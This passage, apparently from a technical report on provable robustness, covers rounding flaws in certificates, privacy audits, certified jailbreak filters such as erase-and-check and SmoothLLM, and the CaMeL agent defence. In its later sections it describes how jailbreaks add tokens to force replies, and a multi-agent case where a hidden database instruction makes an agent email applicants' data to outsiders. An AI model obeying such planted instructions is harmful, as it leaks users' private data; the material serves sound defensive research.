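The clinic would still need to know how the classifier performs with other cameras and on other groups of patients, and whether its diagnoses lead to the right treatment. Researchers have begun to test skin-cancer software in this way. As HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and her colleagues followed 8,391 patients at two hospital sites where the software could discharge people with harmless marks without a doctor's review. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in face-to-face care. Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers found no harm in the available follow-up. A norm-ball certificate could not have established any of these results, and the trial does not show what a deliberately altered image could do to the software.

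## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

The theorems behind these certificates are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps about 7 significant decimal digits in 32 bits or 16 in 64 bits. They round the result of most calculations, so a program can report a certified radius larger than the one the theorem allows.

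### Rounding at the edge of the ball

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for inputs that exploit this error. They began with linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. Their attack moves an input straight towards the decision boundary until it reaches the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in their last digits. For one handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the program computed a radius of 333.6087764918925, but a slightly smaller change, of length 333.6087764918924, changed the label from 1 to 0.

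The attacker's measurement of length also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two tests. The weak test checks that the length computed by ordinary software is within the radius, while the strong test checks that a guaranteed upper limit on the true length is within it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, which should be zero throughout.

| Certified model | Weak test (%) | Strong test (%) |
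|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50 | about 5 |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits | up to 23.2 | up to 0.16 |
| Tiny network, verified with β-CROWN | 2.6 | – |
| Small network, verified with a mixed-integer solver | 15.8 | – |

The rate for random classifiers levels off at 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time.

Most of these violations matter little in practice, since an input just inside the computed radius is no more dangerous than one just outside it. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not restore the proof, because the rounding error can be large. Jin and colleagues made it grow to about 1,000 by choosing numbers for that purpose. They fix the problem with interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and they report the lower limit of the radius. This stopped every attack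 on the random linear classifiers, the only models they tried it on.

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) note that bound-propagation verifiers often already account for rounding errors. They expect these errors to be very small in Lipschitz networks, around 10⁻⁸ per layer with 32-bit numbers, because such networks cannot amplify them much. With 16-bit numbers the errors are nearer 10⁻⁴, so computing certificates at that precision would require more care.

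### A false certificate for randomized smoothing

Rounding can do far more damage to randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein demonstrated this with a classifier that takes a single number, x, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and answers 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1.

On a computer, the classifier's answer depends on which point the noise was added to, because that affects the last digits of x. For example, a machine might keep three significant digits, and the classifier might subtract 8.24 and then add it back. A noisy copy of 8.24 might be 8.24 + 0.0317, which the machine rounds to 8.27. Subtracting 8.24 leaves 0.03, and adding it back gives 8.27 again, so the answer is 1. Adding the same noise to zero gives 0.0317. Subtracting 8.24 gives −8.21 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.03 instead of 0.0317, so the answer is 0.

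With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, nearly every noisy copy of the input 210/255 is classified as 1, and the usual procedure certifies a radius of at least 1.26. But the input 0 is 0.82 away, inside that radius, and only 46% of its noisy copies are classified as 1, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0 there.

Cohen and colleagues' proof fails here because it requires the sets of possible noisy copies of two nearby images to overlap. Without that overlap, the votes at one image are not evidence about the other. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image has a neighbour, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, for which a noisy copy of the original has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour. A classifier that uses the last digits can therefore treat the two images' noisy copies quite differently.

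They used this to build a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two classes. On 1,000 test images, it has a certified accuracy of 100% at an L2 radius of 3, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test set could use this classifier for the test images and an ordinary network for all others, then show a regulator the false certificates. Voráček and Hein found no sign that ordinary training produces such a classifier by accident.

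### The sound procedure

The repair relies on image files storing whole-number levels from 0 to 255. It rounds each noisy value to a whole number before the network receives it. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.

The program shifts each pixel value by a whole number of levels instead of adding Gaussian noise to it, so no rounding is required. It calculates in advance, to as many digits as necessary, a table of how likely Gaussian noise would be to produce each shift, then uses a random 64-bit integer to choose a shift from the table. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that the 64-bit limit affects any value is below 0.0004%, and the program can detect such cases and count them against the certificate.

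For the one-number classifier above, the new procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is less than the distance to zero. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the usual results. The time per CIFAR-10 certificate rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when every image shared the same set of noise, and to 31.7 seconds when each image got new noise. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, drawing new noise for each image raised the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds.

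Sharing noise is valid for measuring accuracy on a fixed test set, but it is risky in a deployed system. An attacker who learned the noise could search for an input whose noisy copies happened to produce the wrong majority vote.

### Random numbers that an attacker can predict or change

The same danger arises with ordinary random number generators, which calculate their output from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can predict the noise. Voráček and Hein therefore recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical test can distinguish from true randomness.

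Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, considered an attacker who alters the random number generator. Their most effective change fixes the one bit in each 64-bit number that determines the sign of the noise, so that all the noise is positive. The noisy copies then lie on one side of the image, and the vote leaves out any wrong labels the model would give on the other side.

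On CIFAR-10, the attack made the certified radius more than 1.5 times too large for 28% of the images that kept the same label, and 81 times too large in the worst case. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes, no radius can exceed 0.80, so the correct radius in the worst case was below 0.01. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard tests of randomness did not detect the attack at their default settings. An attacker needs deep access to the victim's software, but Dahiya and colleagues point out that the US National Security Agency once got a weakened random number generator into an official standard.

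### Valid counts and lucky draws

A smoothing certificate also depends on correct statistics. The program must use a lower confidence bound instead of the raw share of votes, because the raw share would give an infinite radius whenever the vote was unanimous. It must also fix the number of votes in advance, because stopping as soon as the lead looks large would favour lucky streaks. The base classifier must not change its behaviour between calls. Voráček and Hein mention one that answers 0 a million times and 1 from then on, which could receive a certificate before it changed.

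Even a correct program has a small chance of issuing a false certificate each time an attacker submits an input. If it draws new noise for every submission and each certificate has the full permitted 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false certificate in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Lowering the permitted chance to one in a million cuts this to 0.1% and barely shrinks the certified radius.

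A lucky draw helps the attacker little when there are many votes. If the top label's true share is 90%, σ is 0.5 and the program counts 100,000 votes, the radius should be at most 0.641. The largest radius from 1,000 attempts would typically exceed this by less than 0.001, and the attacker would need tens of millions of attempts to get a radius 1% too large.

Chance affects a prediction more when the program takes only a few votes. With two labels, if the right one would get 52% of the votes in the long run, the wrong one still wins a majority of 100 votes about 31% of the time. This may explain another result from Jin and colleagues, who reported attacks on smoothed classifiers that succeeded on up to 21.1% of images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it. They object that the attack tried many candidates per image and accepted a bare majority for the wrong label, without checking whether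 the lead could be due to chance. The 21.1% rate was with 100 votes, and it fell to 4.8% with 10,000 votes at the same noise level. More votes reduce sampling error but not rounding error, so the drop supports their objection.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Privacy researchers have a standard way to catch such mistakes. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy places on membership inference shows the smallest ε consistent with a successful attack:

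ε ≥ log[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

An audit runs the attack many times and calculates a lower bound on ε at a chosen level of confidence. If the bound is above the claimed ε, the claim is false at that level of confidence (*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, 2026).

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in a corner. They guessed that a model had seen the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64.

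The guess was "seen" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and 174 of those that had not. Under the claimed ε, the first figure should be at most about 1.2 times the second. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in 10 billion. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They had chosen the image and the threshold in preliminary runs and discarded those models so that a lucky choice could not distort the result.

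The cause was a mistake in the code. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's gradient was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, but the model was much less accurate with the right amount.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

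Researchers have also developed audits that need only one training run instead of thousands. The auditor tries to guess which of many known examples were in the training data. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines the limits of this approach, which can leave a gap between the measured and the true ε.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that more compute-intensive audits of DP-SGD come within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of threat models, including one in which the attacker controls a training example's gradients. The proven ε therefore does not greatly overstate the privacy loss against such attackers.

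Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined the programs' internal steps as well as their output. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the result of every noisy step. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, using the same random numbers and substituting the recorded results. Any other difference between the runs shows that private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

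Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. In SmartNoise, one function cleaned the data but then used the uncleaned version, so a single extreme record could have an unlimited effect. MOSTLY AI's software sometimes applied two noisy steps but counted the privacy loss from only one. Another error in SmartNoise made its accounting too cautious, which did not weaken privacy. Their tool found no violations in several other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy, but they stress that an audit can prove that a library fails, not that it is correct.

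Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD, divides the noisy total by the expected group size, which it calculates from the number of training records. If the guarantee covers whether a person's record is present at all, that number is private too. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof covers the noisy total but not this division.

The division matters because it changes the size of the noise. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 records makes the noise 0.1% smaller. An attacker who knows the other records and sees 10 million noisy numbers can measure the noise to within about 0.02%, precisely enough to detect the extra record. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, an attacker who misses half the members has a false positive rate below 20%, whereas the usual guarantee implies a rate above 40%. Their audits of four implementations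 found more leakage than that guarantee allows, though only on small datasets. Dividing by a number that does not depend on the data would avoid the problem.

### Testing a certified system

A certified defence therefore still needs testing, but the tester only has to look for a single failure within the certified radius that sampling error cannot explain.

Standard attacks are poorly suited to checking whether the proof holds for the running program. Jin and colleagues found that searches such as PGD miss failures that lie just inside the computed radius. Attacking the images would not reveal a predictable random seed either. The tester has to examine the assumptions about the code that the theorem depends on, such as the source of the noise and the declared sensitivity.

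Fixing a certified system also achieves more than patching an uncertified one against a single attack. Correcting the noise in Backpropagation Clipping restores a bound on the success of every membership inference attack, if the rest of the code is correct. Cebere and colleagues recommend building private programs from components that experts have checked, as the OpenDP library allows, to reduce the risk of further mistakes.

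## Guarantees for language models and agents

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee limits what the model can reveal about its training text, but it does not cover the prompts people later give it. A developer would also like a proof that no jailbreak produces forbidden content and that no instruction hidden in an email takes over an agent. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying a whole model of this kind, including how it writes text and follows instructions, remains challenging. Researchers have instead proved properties of smaller parts, such as the filter that checks a prompt or the program that carries out an agent's actions.

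### Why norm balls do not fit text

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, point out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for text, because tokens do not change in small steps. Researchers usually count the changed tokens instead, but even a few changes allow an enormous number of attacks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 10 million variants that differ in one token, and more than 10^20 that differ in three.

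The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "always" with "never" can reverse an instruction, while 20 tokens of gibberish at the end of a request may leave its meaning intact. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that jailbreakers have no reason to hide their changes. People can easily spot the gibberish that automated attacks add, but the attacks still work.

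Added words can also change the right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse it and explain the danger. The complete prompt is arguably harmless, so a filter would be right to change its answer.

The output causes another problem. An image has one correct label, but a model can answer a question acceptably in many ways, and a proof that the wording never changes would be useless. Chen and colleagues describe three yes-or-no properties that a researcher could certify instead:

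- A filter still flags the harmful prompt.
- The model does not begin its reply with "sure", the opening that many attacks try to force.
- A judge considers the reply safe.

The second property does not cover attacks that aim for a different opening. The third is the most general, but any guarantee for it depends on the judge. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses such a judge to certify models that write text about images. A smoothing certificate usually uses 100,000 samples. A model that writes one reply every five seconds would take almost six days to produce them.

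### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues certify a filter against an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful prompt. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt it receives and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The program runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter flags that version, the program blocks the attacked prompt, whichever tokens the attacker added.

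Certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which can be measured without attacks. A filter made from the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for this task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. With 120 prompts, its true rate could be as low as about 97.5%.

The certified accuracy is the same for 5 added tokens as for 50, but the number of checks differs. The table gives the number of checks when the system receives a 100-token prompt.

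| What the attacker may add | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 166,751 |

To cover up to three separate tokens in a 100-token prompt, the defence has to check 166,751 versions: the whole prompt, 100 versions without one token, 4,950 without two and 161,700 without three. Covering up to 20 separate tokens would take more than 10^20 versions. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the defence using DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two separate tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

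More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Checks on the same prompt are not independent, and the measured false-alarm rates are much lower. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version blocked 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 2%. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, so they may be easier to recognize as harmless than borderline requests from real users.

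The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, because the reworded version is a new prompt. If the filter fails to flag it, erasing tokens is unlikely to help. Kumar and colleagues also don't certify that harmless prompts get through, because a user has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. That reasoning is less convincing for an agent that reads other people's messages, since a sender could add a forbidden sentence to get an email blocked.

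### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. The program makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and collects the model's replies. A judge decides which replies are jailbroken, and the program returns one that agrees with the majority.

The method works against many automated attacks because small changes to the text they add can make them fail. In one test, changing 10% of the added characters reduced the attacks' success rate to below 1%. From this, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its added text have changed. They then calculated the chance that enough copies contain at least k such changes for the majority to be safe.

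Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images makes no assumption about how an attacker chose the change, but SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack fails once enough of its characters are changed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks that survive those changes. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. The attack's success rate falls roughly exponentially as more characters change, but does not reach zero. In one of their fitted curves for Llama 2, it is still 9.7% after ten changes.

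They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In their worked example, a company wants to stop an attack at least 95% of the time. A curve fitted to attack results gives a success rate below 5% after six changes, so k is 6 and ε is 0.05. If the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and the program changes 24, each copy stops the attack with a probability of about 93%. A vote among ten copies is then more than enough to meet the company's 95% target.

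A weakness of this calculation is that the curve is an average over many attacks. If one attack text in 20 always survived the changes and the rest always failed, the average success rate would also be 5%, but voting would not stop the text that survives. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Their guarantee extrapolates from attack tests, so a new kind of attack needs a new curve. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences against jailbreaks, which developers can apply to any particular algorithm.

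### Certified filters for text and images

Chen and colleagues removed the assumption about the attack by certifying a filter and looking for the worst filter consistent with its votes, as Cohen and colleagues did for images. The calculation is simplest when the noise hides tokens. Suppose the program hides each token with probability β and the attacker replaces d tokens. A noisy copy gives no sign of the attack if all d replaced tokens are hidden, which has a probability of β^d. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − β^d of the copies. If the filter flags a share p of the copies of the original prompt, it still flags at least

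p − (1 − β^d)

of the copies of the attacked one.

With β = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this bound is 49% after one replacement, 11.5% after three and 0.6% after six. After seven, it guarantees nothing. A majority vote could not certify even one replacement, so Chen and colleagues use a much lower threshold for blocking a prompt. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold, 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. A low threshold allows larger certificates but makes false alarms more likely, since one suspicious copy among 10,000 exceeds it. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less accurate.

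Replacing tokens with random ones gives certificates at least as large as hiding them does. Using random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. For a filter based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt.

Delattre and colleagues extended the method to prompts that combine text with an image. They calculated the worst case for changes to both parts together, because separate certificates for the text and the image do not rule out an attack that changes both, each within its own limit. They tested the method on 400 memes that a safety filter flagged as harmful, although it flagged neither the text nor the image alone.

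| Certificate | Average L2 radius for the image | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both together | 3.76 | 3.07 |

In the last row, the image radius allows for one added token. The averages cover only the 100 memes for which some method gave a useful certificate. Certified accuracy was 38% with a limit of three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, and close to zero with five or more tokens. Each input took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller certificates.

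When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the joint certificate covered only 0.33 tokens on average. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one. If the change alters the prompt's meaning, the filter should change its answer, so a better proof cannot extend the certificate to cover it.

These certificates are too small to cover the best-known automated jailbreaks, which add about 20 tokens. Erase-and-check covers 20 added tokens because one of its checks runs on the original prompt without any noise, and a single flagged check is enough to block the attack.

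Cheng and colleagues use a different kind of noise. They show the model a random selection of k of the user's N tokens, keep the developer's own instructions intact, and take a vote on whether to refuse. They report that the success rate of one kind of automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a test result, and the formula they give for the certificate is unsafe. It certifies R changed tokens if

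p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two answers and P is the chance that a selection contains no changed token.

If N is 100, k is 10 and R is 5, then P is 58%. If 60% of the selections lead to a refusal, the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is −0.17, so the formula gives a certificate. But the attacker's tokens appear in 42% of the selections. If all of those originally led to refusals and the attack reverses them, only 18% of the votes are still refusals. A valid certificate would require more than 92% of the original votes to be refusals.

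Other guarantees cover the material a model works from. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using passages found by a search, and an attacker may plant false ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the passages in a way that limits how far planted ones can shift the overall meaning, and certifies an upper bound on that shift. The method mainly addresses false information rather than hidden instructions. As with Xia and colleagues' guarantee for image features, a small shift in the input to the next stage does not by itself guarantee the right answer.

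### CaMeL: limiting what an agent can do

Hidden instructions are a greater danger when a model can send emails or move files, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not try to make the model recognize such instructions. It limits what they can cause. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

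1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program that carries out the request. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted material.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material, for example to summarize it, but cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every use of a tool.

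CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan. If a user asks it to send Ben a summary of some meeting notes, an instruction in the notes to email a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step. The security rules also protect data. For example, a rule can forbid sending private information to anyone not authorized to read it.

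CaMeL's guarantees do not cover the behaviour of the models themselves, so the instruction in the notes could still make the second model write a false summary, which Ben would receive. If the user asks for an email to be sent to a client when the notes mention a delay, anyone who can edit the notes can trigger that email. CaMeL is also designed for trusted users, so it does not prevent jailbreaks.

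The restrictions reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this loss as comparatively modest in tests on AgentDojo, where CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or limit the available tools. They expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python has features, such as its error handling, that make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on repetition.

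### When agents instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent had to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. It got the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. All three agents used CaMeL with GPT-5.2, but without extra security rules for data.

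The attackers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, so it did not affect their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added sending the email to its plan.

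The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions, and its program handles the data later. On MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the benchmark alone would hardly have revealed the problem. The demonstration is better evidence because it shows exactly how the guarantee fails. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but the loss is modest for the most capable models.

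### The NIST proof

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The announcement, EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, compares the result to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

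Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that forbids some prompts. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. He proves that for every such checker, some true statement about a forbidden prompt has no proof that the checker accepts.

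The argument follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The statement "every program that outputs prompt x is more than a million bits long" must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many such prompts and only finitely many shorter programs. Suppose a program searches all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, then outputs that x. Writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If the whole program is shorter than a million bits, it has output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof. If the fixed part is longer than a million bits, replacing one million with a larger number gives the same result.

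Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the statement that cannot be proved is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. The argument works just as well for harmless prompts, and Vassilev extends it to all prompts. The theorem also applies to the checker of a system that blocks everything or accepts only 50 approved questions, even though no forbidden prompt can get past that system's finite set of rules.

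A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. Vassilev assumes that a real policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts, and notes that nobody has the resources to test every prompt.

His examples of ambiguous language are better support for the practical conclusion. A historian, a student or a thief could ask to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use, and it may not be possible to tell which from the words alone. The record of successful attacks also supports the practical conclusion.

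Vassilev's conclusion, if correct, does not rule out certificates, which are much narrower in scope. Erase-and-check guarantees that if the filter flags a particular request, the system also blocks that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end. It does not guarantee that the filter will catch a different wording, and the Llama 2 filter missed 8% of harmful prompts even without an attack. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on recognizing harmful prompts. Similarly, no prompt can make an agent send email if the agent has no way to send it.

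### Continuous testing and updating

In the NIST announcement, Vassilev recommends three continuing activities. Teams of testers should search for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them, and developers should update the guardrails against each discovery. Organizations should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. His proof doesn't rule this out, because it gives no method for finding a prompt that works.

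Some of this testing can be automated. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, recommends running a standard set of attacks whenever a developer changes a model, its instructions or an agent's settings. A standard set can detect old weaknesses that return, but finding new ones still requires adaptive attacks.

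Updates can also cause false alarms, as retraining did with the detector WARD-2B, so developers need to measure false alarms after every update. Developers who use erase-and-check can recalculate its certified accuracy by running the new filter once on each unaltered harmful prompt in the test set.
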